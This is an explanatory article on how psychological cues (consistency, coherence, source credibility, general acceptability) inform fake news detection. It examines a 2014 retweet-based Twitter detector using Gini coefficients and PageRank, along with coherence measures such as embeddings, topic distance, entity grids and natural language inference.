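# Cognitive cues in fake news detection: message consistency, coherence, source credibility and general acceptability

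## How people judge whether a message is true

Fake news detection is the task of separating false or misleading news from accurate news, usually with software that labels or scores articles and social media posts. Some detectors learn from wording alone, while others draw on psychology and measure cues, which are the properties of a message, its source or its reception that people use to judge whether it is true. Misinformation is false or misleading information, regardless of motive, and disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive.

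In an invented example, a post in a town's Facebook group announces that from 1 June the council will fine residents £80 for watering their gardens at night. It says that a council engineer has confirmed this and that the water meters installed this spring will show who breaks the rule. A resident can judge the post in four ways. It is consistent with what they already believe if they think the council is greedy. It is coherent, because the meters explain how the council would catch offenders and no part of the post contradicts another. Its source seems credible, because an engineer would know, although the post gives no name. Other people also seem to believe it, since six hundred neighbours have shared it. The post does well on all four counts, but it is false. The person who invented it spread disinformation, while the neighbours who believed it and shared it spread misinformation.

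The four questions correspond to four cues. Message consistency is how well the message fits what the reader believes, and message coherence is how well its parts fit together. Source credibility is the expertise and trustworthiness that readers attribute to the source. General acceptability is the extent to which other people appear to accept the message.

### Where the four questions come from

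*Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) reviews why false beliefs survive correction. According to the review, listeners in ordinary conversation assume that speakers are trying to be truthful, relevant and clear, and some psychologists have argued that people must briefly accept a statement to understand it. Doubting a claim takes attention and motivation, and when people do evaluate one, they consider only a few of its features, which the review reduces to the four questions.

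Research on persuasion has long found that people accept messages consistent with their other beliefs, and that they then resist correction because giving up the new belief would create contradictions elsewhere. The interest in coherence comes largely from studies of juries, whose members fit the evidence into a story and trust the story that explains it without contradiction. Source credibility helps readers who lack the time or knowledge to weigh the message itself, though readers often overlook signs of it. In one experiment that Lewandowsky and colleagues cite, messages denying climate change had much the same influence whether readers learned that Exxon or small donors had paid for the research. For general acceptability, the review cites the psychologist Leon Festinger, who in 1954 described social consensus as a "secondary reality test".

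The list is therefore a synthesis of several literatures, not the result of an experiment that counted the questions people ask, and other researchers have grouped the criteria differently. Norbert Schwarz, a social psychologist who co-wrote the 2012 review, uses five criteria in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade* (Schwarz, Newman and Leach, 2016): the original four, plus whether much evidence supports the claim. The paper also describes a careful and a quick way to judge each criterion. A careful reader looks for evidence, for example, while a hurried reader notices how easily evidence comes to mind. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. In an experiment described in the paper, participants read about a historic battle in Nepal and then listed either two or ten reasons why it might have ended differently. Those who listed ten thought a different outcome less likely, even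 though they had produced more reasons for it, apparently because the later reasons were so hard to find.

Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, start from the web, where authorship is often unclear and few readers check much. They treat credibility as a perception in the reader, so that two people can judge the same page differently without either misreading it. They list six heuristics, or rules of thumb, which Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010), in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*, drew from focus groups with 109 participants:

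- reputation: trust a source whose name you recognise;
- endorsement: trust what others trust;
- consistency: trust what an independent source also reports;
- self-confirmation: trust what agrees with your own beliefs;
- expectancy violation: distrust a site that breaks your expectations, for instance with spelling mistakes;
- persuasive intent: distrust a source that seems to be selling something.

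In this list, "consistency" means agreement between sources, which is close to general acceptability, while fit with the reader's own beliefs is listed under self-confirmation. People who build fake news detectors use the word in both senses, so a feature called "consistency" can measure either. The table below shows how the three schemes correspond, and its middle columns follow Schwarz and colleagues.

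| Cue | Careful check | Quick check | Nearest online heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message consistency | Compare the claim with what one knows | Does it feel right? | Self-confirmation |
| Message coherence | Test whether the parts follow logically | Does the story flow? | Expectancy violation, in part |
| Source credibility | Look into expertise and competing interests | Is the source familiar? | Reputation; persuasive intent |
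| General acceptability | Consult polls or statistics | Does the claim sound familiar? | Endorsement; consistency between sources |
| Supporting evidence | Look for corroboration in research or news reports | Does evidence come easily to mind? | No direct counterpart |

### Why easy claims feel true

The quick checks are all based on processing fluency, which is how easily a person takes in information. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) explains why people might reasonably rely on it. A coherent text is easier to follow than a contradictory one, and a claim is easier to take in when it agrees with the reader's beliefs. Readers can therefore use this ease to judge whether a message is true, with less effort than analysis would take.

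How easy a message is to process is an unreliable guide to its truth, because people notice the ease far better than they notice where it comes from. A muddled argument, tiredness and poor light can all make a text hard to follow, and the difficulty feels much the same in each case. When asked whether a claim is true, readers answer from that feeling. Lewandowsky and colleagues list experiments in which people more often judged a statement true when it had stronger colour contrast, when it rhymed, or when the speaker had a familiar accent, none of which affects whether the statement is true.

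Psychologists have studied repetition more than any other incidental source of ease. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies and found that repeating a statement raises its perceived truth by a little over a third of a standard deviation, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The dominant explanation is fluency. A rival account is that repetition strengthens the links between concepts in memory, and the coherence of those links makes the statement seem true. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) found that one earlier exposure made readers rate even claims against their own position as truer, although they still gave higher ratings to claims on their own side.

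The four cues are therefore not independent evidence. After a resident has scrolled past the garden post three times, familiarity alone may make it seem more plausible, easier to read and more widely believed.

### How well people tell true news from false

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 303 results from 67 articles, in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. They measured discernment as the average rating of true news minus the average rating of false news. They measured skepticism bias as how far the ratings of true news fall below the top of the scale, minus how far the ratings of false news rise above the bottom. A positive bias means that people err more by doubting true news than by believing false news. For example, if people on a scale from 0 to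 1 rate true items 0.60 on average and false items 0.36, discernment is 0.24 and skepticism bias is 0.40 minus 0.36, or 0.04.

Discernment was large, with average ratings of true and false news 1.12 standard deviations apart. Where Pfänder and Altay had ratings from individuals, about 80% of them rated true news above false news. There was also a smaller bias, of 0.32 standard deviations, towards doubting true news. This seems hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept messages by default. One possible reason is that the default comes from conversation, where most of what people hear is true. Brashier and Marsh explain the bias towards acceptance this way in *Judging Truth*. Trust in news, by contrast, is low in much of the world, and asking participants to rate accuracy may also make them more wary.

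The choice of news items also affects the result. Most of the studies took their false items from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Three articles used headlines that researchers collected from news outlets as they appeared, and their participants showed less discernment and tended to believe too much. Readers most need help with new headlines, which no fact-checker has yet dealt with, so the pooled figure probably overstates how well people judge news in everyday life.

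In the meta-analysis, discernment did not differ significantly between studies that displayed each item's source and studies that hid it. These studies also differed in other ways, so the result is weak evidence against source credibility as a cue. Pfänder and Altay also note that the public's trust in particular outlets closely matches fact-checkers' ratings. The evidence on political fit as a cue is firmer because experimenters varied it within the same samples. Participants were far more sceptical of news that went against their politics, by 0.78 standard deviations, but they separated true from false about equally well whether or not the news fit their politics.

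### Cues to belief and cues to falsehood

Political fit, then, is a strong cue to belief and a poor cue to truth. It could hardly be otherwise, since the same headline suits one reader and offends another while the facts stay where they are. A detector needs something else from a cue: diagnostic value, which is how much more often the cue appears with false messages than with true ones, or the reverse. The usual measure is a likelihood ratio:

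likelihood ratio = share of false messages with the cue ÷ share of true messages with the cue

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 articles, 200 false and 800 true, and the cue is reliance on an unnamed source, as in the garden post. If 120 of the false articles (60%) and 160 of the true ones (20%) have the cue, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. Before anyone looks for the cue, the odds that an article is false are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Finding the cue triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, however strongly the cue swayed readers, and with a ratio below 1, finding the cue would make the article more likely to be true.

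Psychologists have mostly measured how the four cues affect belief. It takes a further argument to show that the cues can help distinguish true news from fake news. In *Fake News Theories*, Cao, Metzger and Zafarani (2026) argue that true news gives more weight to informing people, while fake news mainly aims to attract attention and persuade, for money or political gain. Drawing on a range of theories, they predict that fake news will be less coherent than real news, contain more internal contradictions, offer less supporting evidence, come from less reputable sources and agree less with what other outlets report.

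These predictions are plausible for careless falsehoods but less so for skilful ones, because the same theories describe what makes a message convincing. If coherent stories persuade, a writer who wants to persuade has good reason to write one. Readers' choices about what to share can have the same effect, even if nobody intends it. Suppose that 30% of all false stories contradict themselves, against 10% of true ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If readers ignore most of the contradictory stories and pass on the others, perhaps only 10% of the false stories that circulate widely will contradict themselves, and the ratio among them falls to 1. Some falsehoods may spread because they satisfy the cues, and a detector most needs to catch the ones that spread.

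How far this undermines a cue depends partly on how hard the cue is to fake. Metzger and Flanagin draw on signalling theory, which holds that the most reliable signals are difficult or expensive to imitate. A writer can quickly remove a contradiction, but winning the agreement of many independent people is harder because no one of them controls the average opinion. A falsehood can also gain credibility by accident. Schwarz and colleagues recount that, around 2000, a hoax about bananas carrying flesh-eating bacteria caught on after a secretary at a University of California agricultural college forwarded it to friends, which seemed to lend it the college's authority.

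### From cue to detector

To use a cue, a program needs a feature, which is a number or category computed from a message or its context, such as the count of unnamed sources. A classifier is a rule that turns features into a label or a score. In Cao and colleagues' formal definition, each article is represented by a list of *n* numbers, and the classifier assigns each list one of two labels, true or fake. Researchers fit the classifier to a set of labelled articles, called training data, and then measure its performance on test data, which are labelled articles they kept out of the training. The first system based on the four questions appeared in 2014 and was designed for Twitter.

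The 1,000 articles above can illustrate the usual measures. A very simple classifier that flags every article relying on an unnamed source would flag 280 articles, of which 120 are false.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged articles that really are false: 120 of 280, or 43%.
- **Recall** is the share of false articles that the classifier flags: 120 of 200, or 60%.
- **Macro F1** starts from the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number (twice their product, divided by their sum) and is high only when both are. F1 is 0.50 for the false articles here and 0.84 for the true ones, and macro F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.67.
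- **AUC** is the probability that the detector ranks a random false article as more suspicious than a random true one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is chance. Here it is 0.70.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. The classifier above labels 76% of the articles correctly. A program that labeled every article true would get 80% right without detecting any fake articles, and its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

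Precision depends heavily on how common false articles are. If only 20 of the 1,000 articles were false and the cue's likelihood ratio were still 3, recall would stay at 60% and AUC at 0.70, but the classifier would flag 12 false articles along with 196 true ones, a precision of about 6%. A detector tested on equal numbers of true and false articles therefore looks far more precise than it would be on an ordinary news feed, where most items are true.

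## The 2014 Twitter system built on the four cues

Kumar and Geethakumari, two computer scientists in Hyderabad, India, designed the first detector based on the four questions and described it in *Detecting misinformation in online social networks using cognitive psychology* (2014). They took the questions from Lewandowsky and colleagues' review and looked for evidence on Twitter that could help readers answer them. Because false beliefs are hard to correct, they wanted to warn people before they shared a falsehood. They proposed a browser plug-in or Twitter app that would rate a tweet and its source but leave the final judgement to the reader.

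### Why the system relies on retweets

Kumar and Geethakumari sorted the measures used in earlier Twitter studies under the four cues, then chose retweets, which pass another account's tweet on to one's own followers. For coherence, they found counts of words, pronouns, question marks and exclamation marks, along with scores for positive or negative sentiment. They noted that these measures are indirect and require heavy computation and labelled examples. Retweets were much quicker to analyse, and the researchers listed them under the other three cues.

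A user may retweet a message because it fits their beliefs, because they trust its author, or because everyone else seems to be sharing it. The retweet looks the same in each case, so we cannot tell from it which cue influenced the user.

The finished system computes only source credibility and general acceptability, both from retweets. Kumar and Geethakumari call consistency and coherence "internal to the user". They expect a reader to check first whether a tweet fits what they know and whether it holds together, and to consult the software only if they are still suspicious. But a coherent falsehood that suits the reader's beliefs arouses no suspicion, so the reader may never consult the software about the messages most likely to mislead them.

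### The steps of the algorithm

1. Keep only the retweets. Kumar and Geethakumari reason that anyone who retweets a message has vouched for it, and that a tweet nobody retweets is unlikely to reach many people.
2. Group the retweets by source, meaning the account that wrote the original tweet.
3. For each source, count how often each user retweeted it, and compute the Gini coefficient of those counts, which measures how unequal they are.
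4. Flag the source as not credible if the coefficient is above 0.5, and set its tweets aside.
5. Rank the remaining tweets with PageRank, an algorithm that computer scientists devised to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.
6. Show the reader both results, and let the reader judge consistency and coherence.

### The Gini coefficient as a measure of credibility

Economists use the Gini coefficient mainly to describe income inequality. Here it measures how unevenly a source's retweets are distributed, counting only users who retweeted the source at least once. The coefficient is 0 if they all did so equally often, and it approaches 1 if one user among many did nearly all the retweeting.

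To compute it, one lists a source's *n* retweeters from the least to the most active. *X*ₖ is the share of users among the first *k* on the list, and *Y*ₖ is the share of all retweets that those *k* users made. Both start at 0 and end at 1. The formula is

G = 1 − Σ (Xₖ − Xₖ₋₁)(Yₖ + Yₖ₋₁), summed from k = 1 to n

Kumar and Geethakumari illustrate their method with a small graph in which a source writes three tweets. Three users each retweet one of them, and a fourth retweets all three, for a total of six retweets.

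| k | Retweets by this user | Xₖ | Yₖ | (Xₖ − Xₖ₋₁)(Yₖ + Yₖ₋₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.375 |

The last column adds up to 0.75, so G is 0.25 and the system would treat the source as credible. Now suppose a source has ten retweeters, nine who retweeted it once and one who retweeted it 30 times. G is then about 0.67, and the system would flag the source. Without the most active user G would be 0, so the verdict depends entirely on one account, which the source may not control or even know about.

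Kumar and Geethakumari treated inequality in retweeting as a bad sign because of a pattern in their data. When they compared sources that human annotators had judged, they found that a small proportion of users did most of the retweeting for the misinforming ones. They took this as a sign of collusion, in which a few accounts work together to push a source's messages. In a companion conference paper, *Identifying Sources of Misinformation in Online Social Networks* (2014), they say they aim to find sources that collude to spread misinformation. They also argue that a source is probably credible when many users accept its messages equally, and that large differences in acceptance suggest that people doubt it.

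### PageRank as a measure of general acceptability

For the ranking, the system builds a graph with two types of node, users and retweeted tweets. Links run from each user to the tweets they retweeted, and from each tweet to its author. The score of node *i* is

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j)

where the sum covers every node *j* that links to *i*, L(j) is the number of links going out from *j*, and N is the number of nodes in the graph. The damping factor *d* is 0.85, the standard value. Every node therefore receives a small fixed score, plus a share of the score of each node that links to it.

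The small graph above has eight nodes (one source, three tweets and four users), so the fixed part of each node's score is 0.15 ÷ 8, or 0.01875. Nobody has retweeted the four users, so each user scores only this fixed part. Suppose that the busy user retweeted all three tweets, two of the occasional users retweeted only tweet A, and the third retweeted only tweet B. The busy user's score is divided equally among the three tweets. Tweet A then scores about 0.056, tweet B 0.040 and tweet C 0.024.

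The system ranks tweets by their number of retweets, with two adjustments that matter more in a large graph. A retweet counts for less if it comes from a user who retweets a lot, and for more if it comes from a user whose own tweets get retweeted. Kumar and Geethakumari regard a tweet as generally acceptable if its score is above the point where the scores level off near zero.

The 2014 paper acknowledges that users could inflate the scores by retweeting one another, and its system uses the Gini coefficient to detect the resulting favouritism. This works only if some users retweet a source more often than others do. If 20 accounts each write one false tweet and retweet the other 19 tweets, every source has 19 retweeters with one retweet each. Its Gini coefficient is therefore 0, even though the retweets raise the PageRank of all 20 tweets.

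### The test on tweets about Egypt and Syria

Kumar and Geethakumari collected tweets on several kinds of event, including natural disasters and terrorist attacks, and reported results for two political crises in 2013. They searched for the keyword "egypt" during the mass protests in Egypt and "syria" after the use of chemical weapons in Syria.

| Dataset | Period in 2013 | Tweets | Retweets | Senders | Retweeters |
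|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 13 August to 23 September | 141,682 | 51,723 | 10,850 | 27,532 |
| Syria | 25 August to 21 September | 104,867 | 44,708 | 11,452 | 25,415 |

Human annotators judged the credibility of the information. Kumar and Geethakumari report that, with the threshold at 0.5, the system found over 90% of the misinforming sources, with a false positive rate under 10%. If that rate is the share of honest sources wrongly flagged, the likelihood ratio is above 9, which would make concentrated retweeting a very strong cue.

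It is hard to know how far to trust these figures, because Kumar and Geethakumari do not report how many annotators they used, what standard the annotators applied, how often they agreed or how many sources they checked. They also don't report the number of misinforming sources, so readers cannot calculate the precision. If only 1% of sources spread misinformation, a true positive rate of exactly 90% and a false positive rate of exactly 10% would mean a precision of about 8%. The real false positive rate may have been far lower than 10%, but the paper gives only the upper limit.

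The pair also seem to have chosen the threshold of 0.5 by looking at sources in their own collections. They call it validated because they checked the users it separated out, but they don't report fixing the threshold first and then testing it on events they had not yet examined. The results therefore show how well the rule fits the tweets used to choose it, and it could do worse elsewhere. The pair describe the coefficients of misinforming sources as always above 0.4, so some could fall below 0.5 and be missed even in their own data.

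Most users in both datasets had a Gini coefficient of 0, which Kumar and Geethakumari take to confirm that most communication is not misinformation. Sparse data would produce the same result. In the Egypt dataset, the average retweeter made fewer than two retweets over six weeks, counting all sources together. A source has a coefficient of 0 if only one person retweeted it or if several people retweeted it once each, whether its tweets are true or false.

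The evidence for PageRank is weaker still. The pair report that it correctly identified the most retweeted tweets and evaluated acceptability correctly in every case. But PageRank computes its scores from those same retweets, so these results show only that the algorithm ranked popular tweets highly, not that the tweets were true.

### Collusion or a loyal audience

Kumar and Geethakumari acknowledge that although every source that deliberately spread misinformation had a high Gini coefficient, so did some sources that spread none. They answer that readers will submit only tweets they already suspect, and that among those tweets a high coefficient will indicate misinformation. This works only if readers suspect the right tweets. The experiments on political fit showed that people doubt news that goes against their politics, whether it is true or false. A reader who distrusts an honest source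 with a few very loyal followers would submit its tweets, and the software would wrongly label them misinformation.

Loyal followers can easily push a source over the threshold. Suppose 100 people retweet a local newspaper during an election campaign. Eighty of them retweet it once, and 20 regular readers retweet it 16 times each. The regulars are a fifth of the users and make four fifths of the retweets, so G is 0.6 and the system flags the newspaper, although nobody has colluded. An opponent could also get an honest source flagged by setting up an account that retweets it dozens of times.

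Earlier research had found concentrated sharing in several kinds of activity. Ghosh, Surachawala and Lerman (2011), in *Entropy-based Classification of 'Retweeting' Activity on Twitter*, studied 687 popular links and measured how widely the sharing of each link was spread across users. Advertisers and dedicated followers of minor celebrities produced concentrated sharing. In an animal rights campaign, three users generated over 3,000 retweets. Successful campaigns and advertisements looked like news because many different people shared them. Concentration seems to indicate how a message is spreading, and perhaps how little it interests people outside a small group, more than whether it is true.

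Their measure, entropy, rises with both the number of users and how evenly they share the retweets, while the Gini coefficient responds mainly to inequality. If three users make 1,000 retweets each, the Gini coefficient is 0, the same as if 3,000 users made one each. Entropy (using natural logarithms) is about 1.1 in the first case and 8.0 in the second. With only two retweeters, the Gini coefficient stays below 0.5 however unequal their shares are. A small group of colluding accounts can therefore escape detection by dividing the retweets equally.

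A later study shows how hard it is to infer collusion from repeated retweeting. In *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation*, Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer (2020) searched over a million tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, for accounts that had retweeted the same source at least twice, each time within ten seconds. The sources that benefited included the Russian broadcaster RT Arabic, but also the news agency Reuters. The researchers found too little evidence that the sources controlled the accounts promoting them. They suggest that the accounts were automated and retweeted popular news for their own ends, such as gaining followers.

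*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) gives better evidence that posting is concentrated in a few accounts for some kinds of unreliable content. Shao and colleagues collected 13.6 million tweets linking to articles from 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations had identified as unreliable. They measured the concentration of each article's posts with a Gini coefficient and found that the more widely an article circulated, the more its posts came from a few accounts. Of the most active accounts, 33% were probably bots, compared with 6% of a random sample of accounts that had shared such articles. This fits Kumar and Geethakumari's suspicion that a few accounts artificially amplify some sources. But the graph of the coefficients covers only articles from unreliable websites, and a likelihood ratio also requires the coefficients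 for articles from reliable ones.

Coordination is often innocent. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, gives activists, social movements and mutual support groups as examples of people who coordinate openly and usually do no harm. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) compared ten state-backed campaigns with legitimate groups that also coordinate, including members of the US Congress and academics. Their classifier used patterns such as mutual retweeting and achieved an F1 score of 0.98 when recognising later activity by campaigns it had trained on. The score fell to 0.71 on campaigns and communities that were not in its training data, mainly because it wrongly flagged legitimate activity more often.

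The Gini coefficient has the opposite problem with a falsehood that spreads by itself. Kumar and Geethakumari believe their method would also work with Facebook's "share" button, so one can apply it to the invented garden post. If each of the six hundred neighbours shared it once, and the author posted nothing else, the Gini coefficient would be 0 and the PageRank score would be high. The system would present the author as credible and the post as generally accepted.

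### How later authors describe the system

Later authors have sometimes credited the system with more than it does. Bhattacharjee, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Disinformation in the Online Information Ecosystem*, a survey of detection and mitigation, cite it as an example of computer scientists borrowing from cognitive science, and write that Kumar and Geethakumari tried to detect disinformation with cues such as consistency, coherence, source credibility and general acceptability. This describes the framework accurately, but the algorithm has no feature for consistency or coherence, and the results provide no evidence about either. *Stance Detection with BERT Embeddings for Credibility Analysis of Information* (2021) cites the work only for the general point that cognitive psychology is important in the spread of misinformation.

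## Measuring coherence inside a text

The 2014 system left readers to judge coherence. Other researchers have tried to compute it from the text alone. Most available measures check whether a text stays on its subject, not whether it contradicts itself. A program that looks only for changes of subject would miss the error in a drought report that stays on topic but gives two different dates for the same council meeting.

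### Similarity between sentences

The simplest method turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then compares two sentences, *u* and *v*, by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The article's score is the average over its pairs of sentences, so it depends on which pairs are included. Suppose a three-sentence article drifts from its subject. The similarity is 0.8 between the first and second sentences and between the second and third, but only 0.3 between the first and third. The average over all three pairs is 0.63, but the average over neighbouring sentences alone is 0.8, which doesn't reflect the drift.

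Singh, Deepak and Anoop (2019), in *On the Coherence of Fake News Articles*, measured an article's coherence by comparing all pairs of its parts, which they represented in three ways. The first averaged the vectors of the words in each sentence. A program had learned these vectors from which words occur near each other. The second described each sentence by how strongly its words are associated with particular Wikipedia articles. The third ignored sentences and compared the people, places and organisations named in the article. They applied all three to 16,991 political articles from the public ISOT collection, about a third of them fake, and to 1,000 health articles they gathered themselves, half of them fake.

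True articles had a higher average coherence score than fake ones in all six comparisons, and five of the differences were statistically significant. The gap was largest with word vectors, at 3.9% for politics and 8.0% for health. With named people, places and organisations, it was a little over 3% in both collections. The Wikipedia method gave both true and fake articles average scores above 0.99, and its gap for health was the one that was not significant.

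How much a gap of a few per cent matters depends on how much the scores vary. The published standard deviations are too small to be consistent with the published p-values, but they are consistent if they are actually variances. In that case, the word-vector scores of true and fake articles differ by about 0.26 standard deviations in politics and 0.5 in health. Assuming normal distributions with equal variance, those differences correspond to AUCs of about 0.57 and 0.64. The scores of true and fake articles do differ in these collections, but they would be a poor way to classify individual articles.

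The gap may also have little to do with falsehood. For the health collection, Singh and his co-authors took true articles from outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times* and fake ones from known misinformation sites. They checked by hand that each article fit its category, but they were still comparing large newsrooms with small websites. They ask whether the lower scores reflect weak quality control or inexperienced writers. If so, the measure detects editing, and an accurate article by an amateur would also score low.

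Sentence length may also contribute. An average over many words tends to lie closer to the average for the whole article, so long sentences look more alike than short ones even when they are no more coherent. True articles in ISOT have longer sentences than fake ones. Singh and his co-authors considered only article length. They argued that it worked against their finding, because fake articles were shorter and a short text has less room to drift off topic.

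### Topic distance between the opening and the rest

A reader who skims sees mainly the opening of an article. In *Exploring Thematic Coherence in Fake News*, Dogo, Deepak and Jurek-Loughrey (2020) asked whether fake articles move further from their opening than true ones do. They split each article after its first few sentences, estimated the mix of topics in each part with a topic model, and measured the distance between the two mixes. A topic model is a program that finds topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, and estimates how much of a text belongs to each one.

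Suppose the opening of an article is 60% about water, 30% about council finances and 10% about crime, and the rest is 20%, 30% and 50% about the same topics. The Chebyshev distance is the largest difference in any topic's share, here 0.4. The Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is about 0.57. A larger distance means less coherence. The table gives the average Chebyshev distances in the seven collections that Dogo and colleagues tested.

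| Collection | Subject | Fake / true articles | Distance, fake | Distance, true | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMT+C | Mixed, including celebrities | 324 / 317 | 0.257 | 0.238 | 0.144 |
| BuzzFeed-Political | Politics | 116 / 127 | 0.237 | 0.215 | 0.045 |
| BuzzFeed-Web | Politics | 331 / 1,214 | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.209 |
| GMI | Politics | 2,695 / 2,852 | 0.458 | 0.424 | 0.048 |
| ISOT | Government, politics | 19,324 / 16,823 | 0.337 | 0.297 | 0.003 |
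| POLIT | Politics | 122 / 134 | 0.244 | 0.194 | 0.0007 |
| SVDC | War in Syria | 312 / 352 | 0.298 | 0.252 | 0.0007 |

Fake articles strayed further from their openings than real ones in every collection, but the differences in AMT+C and BuzzFeed-Web were not significant. In part of AMT+C, crowd workers wrote the fake articles in imitation of real ones, which may have narrowed the gap. When Dogo and colleagues read the articles with the largest and smallest distances, they found that fake openings tended to be shorter, vaguer and less closely connected to what followed.

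The p-values need some caution because ISOT has more than 36,000 articles, and a test comparing them one by one would normally give a value far below 0.003 for a gap of this size. The researchers may instead have tested a few averages, one for each number of topics they tried. They don't report the spread across individual articles, so readers can't calculate an AUC from the table. They tried openings of one to five sentences and chose five because it usually gave the largest gap, which probably overstates the gap.

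Length is again a possible explanation. Fake articles had shorter sentences in all seven collections, so five sentences gave the topic model fewer words, and noisy estimates tend to lie further apart. But length can't explain the whole gap, because in SVDC the sentences were almost equally long (14.0 and 14.6 words) and the gap was still 18%. SVDC's true and fake articles also have a very similar structure, and the fake ones count as fake mainly because they misreport details such as places and numbers of casualties. A difference in house style is therefore a less obvious explanation there than in Singh and his co-authors' health articles.

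### The entity grid

Topic models treat a text as a bag of words. The entity grid also uses grammar and records which people and things recur from one sentence to the next. Barzilay and Lapata devised it in *Modeling Local Coherence* (2008) to help computers order sentences sensibly and to judge automatic summaries.

The grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity (a person or thing), with different names for the same entity ("Microsoft", "the company") merged. A cell contains S if the entity is a subject in that sentence, O if it is an object, X if it has another role, and a dash if it is absent. In Barzilay and Lapata's example, a six-sentence text about the antitrust case against Microsoft, the company's column reads S, O, S, S, –, S. Most of the other 14 entities appear in only one sentence. Barzilay and Lapata expect coherent prose to follow this pattern, with a few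 entities recurring, often as subject or object, and the rest appearing only briefly.

The program then counts transitions, the steps from one row to the next within a column. Fifteen columns with five steps each make 75 transitions. Six go from subject to absent, which gives that transition a probability of 6 ÷ 75, or 0.08. The probabilities of all the transition types can serve as features of the text.

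Cao and colleagues, who include the grid in a classifier with other cues, reduce it to a single number. They take the probability of each transition from a fixed table of how common transitions are and average the logarithms:

c = (1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of transitions and *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th. For a text with three transitions, of probability 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39. Their sum is −3.47, which divided by three gives a score of about −1.16. This is the logarithm of about 0.31, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. A score closer to zero means the entities move through the text in more usual ways.

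A usual pattern in the grid is only indirect evidence of coherence, and even weaker evidence of truth. "The council will fine residents" and "The council will not fine residents" produce identical grids, because the council is the subject and the residents are the object in both. A false date or sum of money need not change the grid either. These limits don't matter in Barzilay and Lapata's ordering task, which compared different arrangements of the same sentences. But a fake news detector has to compare articles about different events by different writers, and a profile of one politician will naturally repeat the same name more often than a round-up of election results.

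### Rhetorical structure and headlines

Rhetorical structure theory describes what each part of a text contributes to the others. An analyst, or a program called a discourse parser, splits the text into clauses and identifies how neighbouring clauses relate. One clause may give evidence for another, restate it, contrast with it or offer an alternative. The analyst or parser then joins the linked clauses into larger units until the whole text forms a tree. The count of each relation becomes a feature.

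Two 2015 studies co-authored by Victoria Rubin applied this to deception, and their findings seem to agree only in part. According to Dogo and colleagues, Rubin and Lukoianova found that deceptive stories were disjunctive, while truthful ones gave evidence and restated information. Singh and colleagues report that Rubin, Conroy and Chen found more restatement in legitimate news, but also more disjunction. Restatement therefore looks like a safer cue than disjunction. An evidence relation shows only that the writer offered support. In the invented post about garden watering, "a council engineer has confirmed this" serves as evidence for the fine, although no engineer said anything.

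Comparing an article's headline with its body is more practical, because many readers see only the headline. A program can measure how similar the two are or classify the body's stance towards the headline. The Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition, used four stance labels: the body agrees with the headline, disagrees with it, discusses it without taking a side, or is unrelated to it. A program would detect a mismatch between the headline "Council bans garden watering" and an article about a proposal to restrict watering at night.

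A mismatch between a headline and its article is good evidence that the headline misleads, and software could warn readers about it without checking whether the article is true. It is weaker evidence about the article's accuracy. An editor seeking clicks can put a misleading headline on an accurate report, and someone who invents a whole story can easily give it a matching headline.

### Contradiction between sentences

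Only natural language inference deals with contradiction directly. A program takes two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The difficulty is combining many such decisions into one score for an article. Cao and colleagues use the share of neighbouring sentence pairs labelled as entailment, which they call logical consistency.

Consider this short report:

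1. The council met on Tuesday evening.
2. A farmer asked for lower water charges.
3. Two residents complained about the state of the reservoir.
4. The mayor promised them an answer by Friday.

Nothing is wrong with the report, but no sentence follows logically from the one before. For example, the council could have met without a farmer speaking. All three neighbouring pairs are neutral, so the report scores 0 out of 3, the lowest possible score. If the last three sentences were replaced with "The council met on Tuesday", "The council met on a weekday" and "The council met", each would follow from the one before, and this useless text would score 3 out of 3.

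Writers add information from sentence to sentence, and new information is neutral by definition, so the entailment share measures repetition more than consistency. It also misses contradictions. If the fourth sentence of the original report read "The council did not meet on Tuesday", it would contradict the first, but the program would compare it only with the third. The score would stay at 0, as it is for the sound version.

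Counting contradictions among all pairs of sentences fits the definition more closely, but even a small error rate produces false alarms. An article of 30 sentences has 435 pairs, so a program that wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of them would report about four in a consistent article. Some real contradictions are also harmless. A reporter may properly quote both a minister who says that a reservoir is safe and an engineer who says that it is not. A useful detector therefore has to work out who makes each statement and count only the contradictions in the article's own voice.

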